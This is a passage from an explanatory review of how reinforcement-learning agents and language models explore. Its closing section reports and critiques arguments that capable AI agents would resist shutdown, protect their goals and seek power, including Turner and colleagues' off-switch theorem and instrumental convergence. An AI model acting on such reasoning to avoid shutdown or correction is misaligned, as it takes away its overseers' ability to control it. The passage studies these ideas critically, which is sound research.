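Mikulik and colleagues also trained a second network to translate the first one's memory into the planner's records, such as its counts of successes and failures on each arm. When the planner acted on these translations, it earned nearly the same reward as the first network. Translating in the other direction worked less well, probably because the first network's memory also contains details that the planner discards, such as the order of the results.

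This is good evidence that training on reward alone can produce something close to the perfect planner, but only if the network can represent the best strategy and training finds it. Mikulik and colleagues warn that either condition may fail on harder tasks, where researchers usually can't compute the best strategy for comparison.

The training tasks also act as the agent's prior. Wang and colleagues trained agents on pairs of arms whose success rates summed to 1, so a result on either arm was evidence about both. These agents performed better than agents trained on unrelated arms when the test arms were linked in the same way, and worse when they weren't.

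### Three proposed conditions

Rentschler and Roberts (2025) tested the three conditions directly in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*. They proposed that an agent trained only to exploit learns to explore if tasks recur, the agent has memory, and training credits actions with rewards in later episodes. They call the training objective greedy because it includes no bonus for exploring. But it counts future reward, as a perfect planner does, so it is not greedy in the sense used so far.

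Rentschler and Roberts adapted Llama 3.2, a language model with about 3 billion parameters, to estimate the value of each action from a record of recent actions, observations and rewards. The tasks were a three-armed bandit and a gridworld in which the agent had to cross a frozen lake without falling into a hole, and earned more the sooner it reached the goal. After each episode, the task changed with probability 1/n, so the agent met each task n times on average. They scaled the rewards so that random choice scores 0 and an agent that already knows the task scores 1.

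| Version | Bandit | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|
| Full version: 30 repetitions, 1,024 tokens of memory, later episodes count | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| 10 repetitions | 0.509 | 0.441 |
| 3 repetitions | 0.325 | 0.254 |
| No repetition | 0.043 | −0.050 |
| 256 tokens of memory | 0.792 | 0.120 |
| 128 tokens of memory | 0.574 | 0.047 |
| 64 tokens of memory | 0.547 | −0.001 |
| 32 tokens of memory | −0.052 | Not reported |
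| Later episodes don't count | Little change | 0.408 |

In the full bandit version, the agent beat Thompson sampling (0.614) and an epsilon-greedy agent (0.499). It did no better than chance without repetition or with the shortest memory. The bandit agent scored higher with 256 tokens of memory than with 1,024, so more memory was not always better.

Surprisingly, in the third condition, an agent trained with no regard for later episodes did about as well in the bandit as one trained to value them. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that it was doing something like Thompson sampling, which draws a random estimate of each option's value from its beliefs and chooses the highest, and so explores without looking ahead. They propose that the network's estimates vary with chance details of its record, so choosing the highest estimate resembles choosing the highest draw. They call this explanation "pseudo-Thompson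 Sampling" and acknowledge that it has no theoretical proof.

To support this, they ran the agent repeatedly on the same bandit, starting each run with a different record of random actions. Its choices varied between runs at first but became more consistent as it gained experience.

### Whether these agents were exploring

Rentschler and Roberts trained the agent in this experiment entirely on data from actions chosen uniformly at random. This supplied the exploration that training needs, more thoroughly than epsilon-greedy would have. Their result can show that the finished agent explores without a bonus, but not that an agent that has to collect its own training data would learn to do the same.

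They also filled the agent's memory with the results of random actions before each test. Differences in these records could explain why the agent's early choices varied, so that variation is weak evidence that the agent was sampling from its beliefs. A greedy agent that mistook irrelevant records for evidence would also vary its choices at first, then choose more consistently as real evidence accumulated.

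Another difficulty is that greedy agents can earn a lot, yet Rentschler and Roberts use reward as their main measure of exploration, on the grounds that agents that don't explore will earn little. In the tests by Duan and colleagues with five arms and 100 rounds, the greedy agent earned 74.8, random choice earned 49.9, and an agent that always knew the best arm would earn about 83.3. The greedy agent would score about 0.75 on Rentschler and Roberts's scale. The tasks differ, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but a score of 0.704 doesn't imply exploration. Rentschler and Roberts did not test a purely greedy agent.

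Their first two ablations have the same problem. An agent without memory, or one that never sees the same task twice, can't benefit from past results, whether it sought them out or came across them by chance. Removing memory or repetition would therefore reduce a greedy agent's reward too.

The gridworld result is more convincing. The agent's score rose from 0.408 to 0.670 when training also counted rewards in later episodes, as one would expect if the agent had learned to give up some reward now to do better later. Its movements only partly fit this explanation. In one example grid, it spread out gradually from the start and later concentrated on routes to the goal. But in some runs it never found the goal, and in others it found the goal early by chance and stopped exploring.

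A more direct test would give the agent the same past results and vary only how many choices remain, as in the horizon task used with people. Wang's eleventh arm is another good test, because an agent that maximizes only immediate reward has no reason to play it.

### When training teaches an agent not to explore

A trained agent may fail to explore even when exploring could earn it more reward, because information benefits an agent only if it can already use it. Suppose an agent in the two-round problem tries the unknown arm first, then makes the right second choice with probability q. It earns 0.927 + 0.167q on average, which exceeds the 1.04 from playing the sure arm twice only if q is above 0.68.

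An untrained agent chooses more or less at random, so its q is about 0.5. At that stage, trying the unknown arm lowers its total reward, so training makes it explore less often. It then gets fewer chances to practise using what it learns from exploring, so q may never improve enough for exploring to increase its total reward.

In *First-Explore, then Exploit*, Norman and Clune (2023) found this failure in several meta-reinforcement learning methods. In their bandit problem, the agent chose among ten arms for 100 rounds. The first arm always gave a reward of 0.5, while the average rewards of the other nine varied around 0 from problem to problem. The best of those nine would average about 1.5, so a good agent should search for it.

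Four of five agents trained with RL², Duan's method, learned to play only the arm with a guaranteed payoff, and earned exactly 50 in total. When Norman and Clune reduced that payoff to 0, agents trained with RL² earned more than twice as much, even though the change lowers the earnings of any given agent that plays that arm.

An alternative method, First-Explore, trains one policy to exploit the information available to it and another to explore. The exploring policy gets credit when its exploration enables the exploiting policy to do better than before. After training, the agent explores for a fixed number of episodes and then exploits.

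| Task | RL² | First-Explore |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit, sure arm pays 0.5 | 56.1 | 127.7 |
| Bandit, sure arm pays 0 | 117.9 | 128.4 |
| Grid with hidden objects worth −4 to 2 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Grid with hidden objects worth 0 to 2 | 7.2 | 11.1 |

In the grid with harmful objects, an agent that tries an unknown object should expect to lose reward, and it must return to a good object more than three times, on average, to make up for that loss. RL² agents learned to stay almost still. In a more complex maze, where a first visit to any of three goals was more likely to lose a point than gain one, they learned to spin on the spot. Norman and Clune chose tasks that would expose this weakness, so their results don't show how common it is in other tasks.

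Training can teach an agent to explore even when exploring means giving up immediate reward, as it did with Wang's eleventh arm. Whether it succeeds may depend on how much skill the agent needs before exploring increases its total reward. After playing the eleventh arm, Wang's agent had to pick the good arm only more than about 15 percent of the time to beat random play among the ten ordinary arms, which finds the good arm 10 percent of the time. The large entropy bonus early in training probably also helped by keeping the agent trying every arm.

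Training can also fail even when exploring doesn't reduce the agent's reward. In *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices*, Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) gave agents one episode to gather information and counted only the rewards in later episodes. They illustrate a "chicken-and-egg problem" with a robot chef, which has no incentive to find the ingredients until it can cook with them, but can't learn to cook until it finds them.

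In their simplest example, one action reveals which choice will earn a reward later. An agent that has learned to undervalue this action tries it only when the epsilon-greedy rule selects it at random. With eight actions and an ε of 0.1, this happens on average once in 80 episodes, and even then the agent may not yet have learned to use the information.

Their method, DREAM, avoids this circular dependence by giving each training problem an identification number. The agent first learns to solve a problem using only its number, while a penalty discourages it from keeping details it doesn't need, such as the colour of the kitchen walls. A separate policy then learns to find the same useful information by exploring, because the agent won't have an identification number to help it with a new problem.

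Liu and colleagues tested this in a grid with buses whose destinations changed from problem to problem. DREAM learned to ride the useful buses in the free episode and ignore the others. In another version, it learned to consult a map. Two methods that trained exploration and exploitation together earned no more reward than an agent that didn't explore.

First-Explore and DREAM both train agents with a separate objective for exploring instead of relying on reward alone. Unlike a perfect planner, an agent in training has to learn how useful information is from its own poor attempts to use it. The separate objective can get the agent through the stage when those attempts don't increase its reward.

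### What makes exploration persist or disappear

Agents that get a bonus for exploring during training may stop exploring once the bonus is removed. HyperX, another method that Norman and Clune tested, rewards agents for reaching unfamiliar states and reduces this bonus to zero by the end of training. In the grid with harmful objects, its agents moved around while the bonus was large and mostly stayed still once it was gone. Training ten times as long only delayed the change.

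Wang and colleagues also reduced their entropy bonus to zero, but their agent kept playing the informative arm. By then it could use the information, so reward alone was enough to sustain the behaviour. This suggests that a temporary bonus produces lasting exploration only if the agent learns to benefit from exploring before the bonus ends.

Designers can also prevent exploration by limiting what the agent remembers. Mikulik and colleagues found that networks that could access only a few recent rounds did much worse than those with full memory, although the amount needed depended on the task. Scale alone may not make an agent sacrifice reward to learn. Norman and Clune note that AdA, an agent that adapts to complex new tasks, always maximized its reward in the current episode.

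Changes to training can also alter how an agent responds to uncertainty. According to *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022), standard meta-reinforcement learning produces agents that optimize only for average reward. The paper describes training methods that make agents sensitive to risk and to gaps in their own knowledge. Such changes could be useful for safety. First-Explore's exploring policy, for example, ignores the losses it causes, and Norman and Clune warn that a robot chef trained this way might endanger people while trying out a recipe. They suggest adding a penalty for unsafe actions to the exploring policy's objective.

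## Whether language models explore, and what training does to it

A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a large body of text. Unlike the agents in the previous section, it learns most of what it knows before it has made a choice and seen the result. Its training text probably includes descriptions of bandit problems and of algorithms that solve them, so it may be able to explain how to explore even if it has never done so.

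Researchers test whether a language model explores by describing a bandit problem in the prompt, adding the results of the model's earlier choices, and asking for its next choice. The model's weights stay fixed during the test, so it can learn only from the record in the prompt.

### Five buttons in a prompt

*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on several such problems. In the main one, the model chose among five buttons. One button paid 1 with probability 0.6, and each of the others paid 1 with probability 0.4. Most games lasted 100 rounds. The researchers varied whether the prompt mentioned the need to balance exploring and exploiting, whether it listed every past result or only each button's number of plays and average payoff, and whether the model could write out its reasoning before choosing. They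 also varied the scenario in which the problem was presented and the form of the answer.

Total reward is a poor measure of exploration in games this short. Always pressing the best button would earn 60 on average and pressing at random would earn 44, but luck alone typically changes a single game's total by about 5. Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore counted "suffix failures", games in which the model never pressed the best button again after some point.

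In a longer test of 20 games with 500 rounds each, GPT-4 with the most basic prompt had suffix failures in more than 60 percent of games. A greedy agent behaves similarly. It permanently abandons the best button in at least 35 percent of games, because that button fails on its first trial 40 percent of the time, and at least one of the other four then succeeds 87 percent of the time. Other combinations of model and prompt failed in the opposite way, pressing all the buttons about equally often without settling on the best one.

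Only GPT-4 explored well, and only when its prompt included a hint to explore, a summary of past results and a request for written reasoning. Over 40 games of 200 rounds, it had very few suffix failures and earned about as much as Thompson sampling. It failed to explore well when the same prompt had a full list of results instead of the summary.

GPT-4 could therefore balance exploration and exploitation if someone else summarized its past results. In a simple bandit, a perfect planner needs only the number of plays and the average payoff of each arm. But Krishnamurthy and colleagues point out that a summary is much less useful when there are many arms, or when each case is different, because each average then rests on only a few results. All three models date from 2023, so these experiments are a starting point for judging later models.

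### Greed, repetition and unused knowledge

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, looked for the causes of such failures in Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. In games with ten arms and 50 rounds, the smallest model tried 40 percent of the arms and the two larger ones tried 65 percent. Without written reasoning, all three tried about 25 percent. With 20 arms, even the largest models tried only 45 percent.

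Leaving some arms untried can be reasonable in a short game. Schmied and colleagues treat an upper-confidence-bound algorithm as the best possible agent, but with 20 arms it spends the first 20 of its 50 rounds trying each arm once. A planner that accounted for the short horizon might stop trying new arms sooner. However, the Gemma models mostly stopped after about ten rounds and favoured the best of the few arms they had seen, and their regret stayed well above the algorithm's.

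The smallest model had a different problem, which Schmied and colleagues call frequency bias. They gave it a record of random choices in which the last choice was repeated up to 100 times. As the repetitions increased, the model came to pick the repeated arm 96 percent of the time, even if its reward was low. The largest model did so only 14 percent of the time, but it was greedy instead. Schmied and colleagues suggest that frequency bias comes from training on text. A model that has learned to continue patterns may treat a list of choices as another pattern and repeat a choice regardless of its reward.

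They also found that the models often failed to explore even when they had correctly worked out how. The models' written reasoning was correct 87 percent of the time, but in 64 percent of those cases they still took the greedy action.

Schmied and colleagues then trained the models with reinforcement learning, which strengthened both the written reasoning and the choices that led to higher payoffs. In the bandit games, the algorithm also credited each choice with later rewards, as in meta-reinforcement learning, but the models started with what they had learned from text.

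After training on rewards, the models explored more and acted on their own reasoning more often. They still explored less well than the best methods, so Schmied and colleagues tested additional aids, such as occasional random choices. Examples of expert play helped, as did letting the model write more before choosing. Training on rewards can therefore strengthen a tendency to explore that training on text left weak, at least in models of this size.

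### Reasoning models that choose experiments

Newer models often write long chains of reasoning before they answer. In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on choosing laboratory experiments: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7. They used seven datasets of existing results, so they could look up the outcome of any experiment a model chose.

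In one task, the model looked for the conditions that gave the highest yield from a chemical reaction. It had to choose a base, a solvent, a temperature, a concentration and one of 12 ligands, which are molecules that bind to the metal catalyst. There were 1,728 combinations, and the model could test five in each of ten rounds.

Akke and colleagues compared the models with statistical methods that estimate the result of every untested combination and the uncertainty of each estimate. On a scale where random choice scores 0 and the best statistical method for each dataset scores 1, the reasoning models averaged roughly 0.7. The reasoning models did better than the statistical methods on some datasets, but no version of the setup clearly beat the average statistical method across all seven datasets.

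To find out how the models chose, Akke and colleagues fitted a formula in which an experiment's chance of selection is proportional to

exp(V × predicted result + U × uncertainty),

where both quantities are measured in standard deviations. A higher V means that the agent favours experiments with good predicted results, and a higher U means that it favours uncertain ones. When the prompt contained no chemistry, only arbitrary labels, U was about −2.8 for the reasoning models. Of two experiments with the same predicted result, a model was therefore only about a sixteenth as likely to choose the one that was more uncertain by one standard deviation. The models avoided uncertain experiments more strongly than any of the statistical methods that predict results, including a greedy one.

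Yet exploration came up in 92 percent of the models' reasoning traces, the text they write before answering. GPT-5-mini, which Akke and colleagues used to read the traces, also scored each one from 0 to 1 for how much the model intended to explore. The researchers compared this score with three measures of what the model then did:

- **Novelty** is the share of components in which a proposed experiment differs from the most similar one already tested.
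- **Rarity** is higher when the components of the experiment have seldom appeared in earlier tests.
- **Coverage gain** is the increase in the share of all available components that the model has tried at least once.

Stated intent did not correlate with novelty or rarity, and correlated only weakly with coverage gain. But the models did not ignore their plans, since 94 percent of the 26,920 ideas for exploration in their reasoning mentioned at least one component that the model then included in its next set of experiments.

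Both findings can be true because a model can try something new while changing very little. Suppose it plans to explore an untested solvent and combines it with the ligand, base, temperature and concentration that have worked best so far. The new experiment follows the plan but differs from an earlier one in only one of five components, so its novelty is 0.2.

The 92 percent figure also doesn't show how often these models would write about exploration without a cue, because the prompt encouraged them to do so. It described the task as active learning, told the model to test hypotheses "to maximize discovery potential", and asked it to explain its strategy.

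### How knowledge from text affects exploration

Knowledge from text helped the models on average, but it sometimes kept them away from the best option. In the reaction task, the best ligand was CgMe-PPh, which appears with palladium in 13 Google Scholar results, compared with about 2,600 for the better-known ligand X-Phos.

| What the prompt contained | GPT-5.4's choices that used CgMe-PPh | GPT-5.4's choices that used X-Phos |
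|---|---|---|
| Real chemical names | 5.6% | 63.3% |
| Arbitrary labels | 48.5% | 12.3% |

When given the ligands' real names, GPT-5.4 chose the best of the 12 less often than it would have by picking at random. In its reasoning, it sometimes described CgMe-PPh as "unknown, high risk" and a possible target for exploration, but then chose another ligand. Qwen3.5 showed a similar but weaker pattern, and the other three models did not show it clearly. Knowledge from text can therefore mislead an agent in the same way an inherited preference can.

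Akke and colleagues concluded that the models overreacted to new data on average, though this case might suggest that they explored little because they held on to what they already believed. The researchers had GPT-5-mini estimate, from each trace, how likely the model thought each component was to belong to the best combination. A rational agent cannot predict the direction of its next change of belief, because it would already have made the change. But changes in the models' beliefs were partly predictable, as high estimates tended to fall and low ones to rise after the next results. This pattern remained after the researchers corrected for errors in measuring beliefs.

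### Whether the models fail to explore or choose not to

Akke and colleagues argue that the models intend to explore but lack the ability to find the most informative experiments. They attribute this to "context-stickiness", a tendency to stay close to the examples already in the prompt. They tested this explanation by changing the models' input.

| Change | Effect on exploration | Effect on score |
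|---|---|---|
| A sentence telling the model to consider every candidate and reduce uncertainty | No significant change in novelty, rarity or coverage gain | No significant change |
| A tool that reports predictions and uncertainty | Stated intent correlated with all three measures | No reliable improvement |
| The same tool, with past results removed from the prompt | Correlations became stronger | No clear change |

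With arbitrary labels and the tool, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 were about a sixth as likely to choose an experiment if it was one standard deviation more uncertain. When the researchers removed the past results from the prompt, this figure rose to about two-fifths. The models could still get what those results implied from the tool, which had learned from them, so listing the results in the prompt seems to have reduced exploration.

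This is good evidence that the list of results affects how a model chooses, but weaker evidence that removing the list "restores exploration", as Akke and colleagues put it. With real chemical names, the novelty of the two models' choices rose from about 0.30 below random choice to about 0.25 below, roughly level with the greedy statistical method. The method with a bonus for uncertainty was only about 0.15 below.

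The claim that the models lack the ability to explore, rather than the willingness, rests partly on the failure of the added instruction. Akke and colleagues tested only one such instruction and acknowledge that this isn't enough for a strong conclusion. The novelty measure would also give a low score to a chemist who deliberately changed one component at a time to see what it does, even if the chemist learned a great deal.

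It is also unclear whether the models explored too little for these tasks. More exploration did not reliably raise their scores, perhaps because searching close to the best result so far works well on some of the datasets. In the same study, removing past results seemed to help more on datasets where uncertainty-guided search works well, but seven datasets are too few to confirm this.

The study covers models available by early 2026. Developers have since released stronger ones, so its findings may not hold for current models. Still, the same broad problem appeared in GPT-4, Gemma 2 and five later reasoning models from different companies. In the models tested, better reasoning about exploration has not reliably led to better exploration.

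### How rewarding right answers narrows a model's choices

Developers also use reinforcement learning to improve a model's reasoning, often on mathematics or programming problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several answers to the same problem, and training makes the correct ones more likely. This usually improves accuracy but also tends to lower policy entropy, so the model's answers become less varied.

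It may seem that rewarding every correct answer equally should preserve all the methods that work. A small example shows why it doesn't. Suppose a model solves a problem by method X with probability 0.6 and by method Y with probability 0.1, and otherwise gives a wrong answer. Both methods always succeed and earn a reward of 1, so the average reward is 0.7. In a simple training algorithm, the model has an adjustable score for each method, and a method's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score. On average, each score changes in proportion to

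probability of the method × (its reward − average reward).

| Method | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| X (correct) | 0.600 | 0.6 × 0.3 = +0.18 | 0.675 |
| Y (correct) | 0.100 | 0.1 × 0.3 = +0.03 | 0.097 |
| Wrong answer | 0.300 | 0.3 × (−0.7) = −0.21 | 0.228 |

Method Y becomes less likely even though it never fails. The model uses X six times as often as Y, so X gets six times as much reinforcement. The entropy of the choice falls from 0.90 to 0.83. If training continues in small steps until the model is right 99 percent of the time, Y's probability falls to about 3 percent. This makes little difference on this problem, but the model may rarely try Y on a later problem that only Y can solve.

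Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found a simple relation between accuracy R and policy entropy H during such training:

R = −a e^H + b,

where a and b are constants fitted to each model and set of problems. As entropy falls towards zero, e^H falls towards 1, so accuracy approaches a ceiling of b − a. If a were 0.2 and b were 0.8, for example, accuracy would be about 0.40 at an entropy of 0.7 and 0.58 at an entropy of 0.1, and it could never exceed 0.60. A model that uses up most of its entropy early in training then has little left to gain.

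The formula describes training runs in which nobody intervened to keep entropy up. It doesn't imply that lowering entropy by itself makes a model more accurate, since a model can also assign high probability to wrong answers. A model trained by another method might exceed the formula's ceiling.

Cui and colleagues traced the fall in entropy mainly to tokens that are already likely and lead to better results than average, like method X in the example. They proposed limiting how much training changes the model at these tokens, either by leaving some out of the update or by penalizing large changes. Another remedy is an entropy bonus, which is also used to train other agents. A third is to reward a group of answers if any one of them is correct, so the model can include an unusual attempt with less risk of losing the reward.

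### Whether the tradeoff comes from measuring single tokens

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic-Space Exploration and Exploitation in RLVR for LLM Reasoning*, argue that the tradeoff in this kind of training is largely an artefact of how researchers measure it. Researchers often take policy entropy as a measure of exploration and the model's confidence in its tokens as a measure of exploitation. If confidence means the average log probability of the tokens the model produces, then

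expected confidence = Σ p ln p = −entropy.

Expected confidence is the negative of entropy, so an increase in one lowers the other by the same amount. For example, if a model chooses between two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, entropy is 0.33 and expected confidence is −0.33. This relation holds for any model on any task, so it can't be evidence of a conflict in how models reason.

Token entropy can also fail to reflect how much a model's solutions differ. A model that gives "so" and "therefore" similar probabilities has high entropy at that point, but both words may lead to the same solution.

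Huang and colleagues instead measure the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that the network computes as it processes each token. They stack these lists into a table and use its singular values, which show how strongly the hidden states extend along each of several independent directions. With p as each singular value's share of their total, they define effective rank as

ER = exp(−Σ p ln p).

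If three directions have equal shares, ER is 3. If their shares are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, ER is about 1.9. Huang and colleagues take a higher ER as a sign of broader exploration of ideas.

Their measure of exploitation, effective rank velocity (ERV), is based on how ER changes as the answer gets longer. At regular intervals, they subtract the average of all earlier values of ER from the current one, and ERV is the average of these differences. A third measure, effective rank acceleration (ERA), is the average change from each difference to the next.

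| ER at three points in an answer | Final ER | ERV | ERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 6 | 6 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The first two answers have the same final ER but different ERV, and the last two have the same ERV but different ER. Huang and colleagues prove in general that neither measure determines the other. They also found a correlation close to zero between the two in answers from a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. They conclude that exploration and exploitation are not inherently opposed in reasoning, and that training can improve both.

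The correlation doesn't support that conclusion. ERV measures how quickly ER grows, which is a kind of broadening, and not whether the model is choosing the option with the highest estimated payoff. Huang and colleagues found that wrong answers often had higher ER and ERV than correct ones. Two measures of how an answer broadens can be unrelated even if the model still loses reward by trying a new method.

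Even with better measures, a lack of correlation would not rule out a tradeoff. Spending on food and travel might be uncorrelated across households because some are richer than others, but each household still has to choose how to divide its money. Similarly, a model given four attempts at a problem can't use the same attempt for both a familiar method and an unfamiliar one.

### What happens to accuracy over many attempts

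Huang and colleagues have stronger evidence from training. They gave models a bonus for answers whose ER or ERV was higher than in recent answers, and used ERA to set the balance between the two. The bonus could change the strength of an answer's training signal by at most half and could not turn a penalty into a reward. They compared this method with GRPO, a standard training algorithm that scores each answer against others to the same problem.

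They measured accuracy on a single attempt, averaged over 15 sets of mathematics problems. They also measured the share of problems that a model solved at least once in 16 to 256 attempts, averaged over five sets.

| Model | One attempt: untrained | GRPO | GRPO with bonus | Many attempts: untrained | GRPO | GRPO with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 31.0 | 41.4 | 43.4 | 59.0 | 61.2 | 64.4 |
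| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.1 | 44.5 | 47.2 | 63.0 | 65.0 | 65.7 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 46.1 | 49.8 | 51.0 | 69.7 | 66.8 | 69.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53.6 | 57.7 | 59.8 | 76.5 | 74.7 | 78.4 |
| Mathstral 7B | 44.2 | 54.0 | 55.3 | 62.0 | 63.6 | 72.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 17.4 | 23.9 | 24.0 | 37.2 | 30.4 | 33.4 |

"Untrained" here means before this round of reinforcement learning. Adding the bonus to GRPO improved both averages for every model. In five repeated training runs with Llama 3.2, it raised accuracy on one attempt from 39.2 to 45.2 percent, and success over many attempts from 59.9 to 62.8 percent.

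Some of the individual gains are less impressive. The largest for Qwen2.5 7B, 21.4 percentage points on a Chinese university entrance exam, appears to be three questions out of 14. Even with the bonus, the model scored 35.7 percent on that exam, below the 42.9 percent it scored before any of this training.

The gains in both columns show that GRPO alone was not making the best use of its training, but they don't show that the tradeoff is absent. In the two-armed problem, replacing the greedy agent with UCB1 improves both what the agent learns and its long-run reward, but UCB1 still gives up reward each time it plays the worse arm.

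The same results also suggest that narrowing is a real effect of training. GRPO raised single-attempt accuracy for all six models, but it lowered the share of problems that three of them could solve given many attempts. This loss is measured by counting solved problems, so it doesn't depend on any measure of single tokens. Both figures rose for the other three models, so this kind of training doesn't always reduce a model's range when it improves the model's usual methods.

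## The dispute over whether intelligence brings autonomy with it

Researchers also disagree about whether a sufficiently intelligent agent would become autonomous, pursuing its own goals and resisting interference. Those who expect this make two separate arguments: that nothing can think without autonomy, and that autonomy helps almost any agent that has goals.

### Part of thinking, or a means to an end

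Morris (2025), in *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)*, argues that every thinking system needs autonomy, the ability to acquire knowledge, and persistence. By autonomy she means that a system's internal processes set its boundaries and let it form its own goals. She borrows the idea from Stuart Kauffman's model of the origin of life, in which a group of chemicals sustains itself because its members produce one another. Similarly, a thinking system must persist to keep learning, and it uses what it learns to persist. Morris concludes that if any of the three fails, the others fail too. She finds all three in trees, slime moulds, economies and AI systems, and thinks people will have to negotiate with advanced AI because they won't be able to contain it.

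This argument moves from weak claims to much stronger ones. A pocket calculator has to keep running to finish a sum, but it does nothing to keep itself running. Morris would reply that a calculator is a preprogrammed tool, whereas an intelligent system forms subgoals that nobody gave it. But a program that proves theorems may break a problem into steps nobody specified and still stop as soon as someone presses a key. Morris's three conditions require a system to form subgoals, but not to resist shutdown.

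The more influential argument comes from the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) reports that Omohundro described self-protection in 2008 as a "drive" of goal-directed systems. Bostrom holds that an intelligent agent could have almost any final goal, but that a few intermediate goals would help with most of them. These include surviving, keeping its present goals and gaining resources. He calls this instrumental convergence. For example, an agent whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi will calculate more if it stays on and has more computers.

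If Morris is right, removing a system's autonomy would destroy its intelligence. In Bostrom's view, an agent protects itself to achieve its goals, so a different goal or a shorter horizon might remove its reason to do so. A capable system without lasting goals would contradict Morris's view but not Bostrom's, which concerns only agents that have such goals. Morris also denies that seeking power is inherent in intelligence. She attributes it to competitive conditions, such as those faced by animals that must eat other organisms to live.

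Fourie is closer to Bostrom. He thinks that an AI system's goals come from its design, training and use, just as a bed's purpose comes from the people who make and use it rather than from the wood. Once people give a system a long-term goal, reaching it requires certain conditions, such as the system's continued operation. He expects that people will have to manage the resulting tendencies because he doubts they can eliminate them.

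### A small world with an off switch

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of this argument into a theorem. Suppose, for example, that an agent can either switch itself off for good or go to a junction, from which it can enter room A, B or C and stay there forever. Each of these states, including being off, has a fixed reward per step. The agent acts optimally given its rewards, but we don't know what they are.

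If the agent maximizes only its average reward over an unlimited future, it will end up wherever the reward is highest. Suppose we draw each reward uniformly at random between 0 and 1. The highest reward is then equally likely to come from room A, room B, room C or being off, so staying on is optimal in three cases out of four. With 99 rooms, it would be optimal in 99 cases out of 100.

This bias depends on how far ahead the agent looks. If its discount factor is d, it stays on when the reward for being off is lower than

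(1 − d) × reward at the junction + d × highest reward among the three rooms.

The junction's reward averages 0.5 and the highest of the three room rewards averages 0.75. The reward for being off is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the chance that it falls below any number in that range is the number itself. The chance that staying on is optimal is therefore 0.5 + 0.25d, where d is the agent's discount factor. This is 50 percent for an agent that optimizes only for the next step and 72.5 percent when d is 0.9.

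Turner and colleagues define a state's power as, roughly, the reward per step that an optimal agent could get from then on, averaged over the possible reward functions. In the example, being off has a power of 0.5 and the junction has 0.75. However, the option with more power isn't always the better choice. In one of their examples, one route gives access to three outcomes, and another leads more directly to two of the same three. The first route gives more power, but it is the best choice only one time in three.

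The theorem holds even if rewards aren't evenly spread. Whenever being off has the highest reward, swapping that reward with room A's makes staying on better. The same is true of rooms B and C, so if the four rewards are all different, 18 of the 24 ways to assign them favour staying on. Turner and colleagues are counting rearrangements like these when they say that "most" reward functions favour avoiding shutdown.

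This reasoning applies equally to the other outcomes. Being off is usually not the best outcome because it is only one of four, and the same is true of staying in room A forever. The result therefore depends on how one counts outcomes. If the agent could choose among three ways of leaving the building before shutting down, and its rewards depended on which it chose, three outcomes would end in shutdown and three would not. Staying on would then be optimal in only half of the cases.

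The theorem also assumes that the world has finitely many states and that the agent can observe it completely and acts optimally. The main results about shutdown apply to agents that maximize average reward over an unlimited future. Turner and colleagues suggest that such agents would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could, but say that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

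### Whether trained agents have random goals

The three-in-four figure is a proportion of possible reward functions, and developers don't choose reward functions at random. If a developer reliably gave being off the highest reward whenever an operator asked for shutdown, the agent would have one of the six assignments, of the 24, that favour shutdown. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they think it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

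Even if goals are random, Bostrom's argument may have less support than the theorem suggests. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Gallow assumed that a superintelligent agent's desires are drawn at random and asked what it would probably do. He found that it would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires or give it more choices later. He found no general bias towards survival, gathering resources or improving its own intelligence.

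The bias towards more choices fits the example with three rooms, but having more choices isn't the same as surviving. A robot locked in an empty cupboard survives with almost nothing to choose from. The biases can also conflict, because an option that leads to more choices later is often less predictable. Gallow says he doesn't know which bias would be stronger in a given decision.

Gallow's method also has a weakness, since it assumes that how much an agent wants one outcome is unrelated to how much it wants another. Real agents probably want similar outcomes to similar degrees. An agent that wants 1,000 paperclips would presumably be almost as satisfied with 999, and a supply of metal would help it make either number. Such agents might therefore benefit from resources more often than agents with random desires.

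Researchers also disagree about whether a rational agent would protect its goals. An agent that did might resist correction. Gallow finds a bias towards keeping present desires, whereas *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep them.

Another objection, which Thorstad makes in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, is that Bostrom moves from the claim that some things would help agents achieve their goals to the claim that agents will pursue those things. Gallow gives the example that being a billionaire would help him achieve his goals, but he is unlikely to try to become one because it would take too much of his time. Similarly, an agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to gather resources first, because that would delay the delivery.

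*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) adds that agents usually have several goals and won't always sacrifice the others to achieve one. Showing that AI systems would disempower humanity therefore requires showing that they would accept the consequences, not just that power would be useful to them. This seems right, but it offers limited reassurance about an agent whose other goals we don't know.

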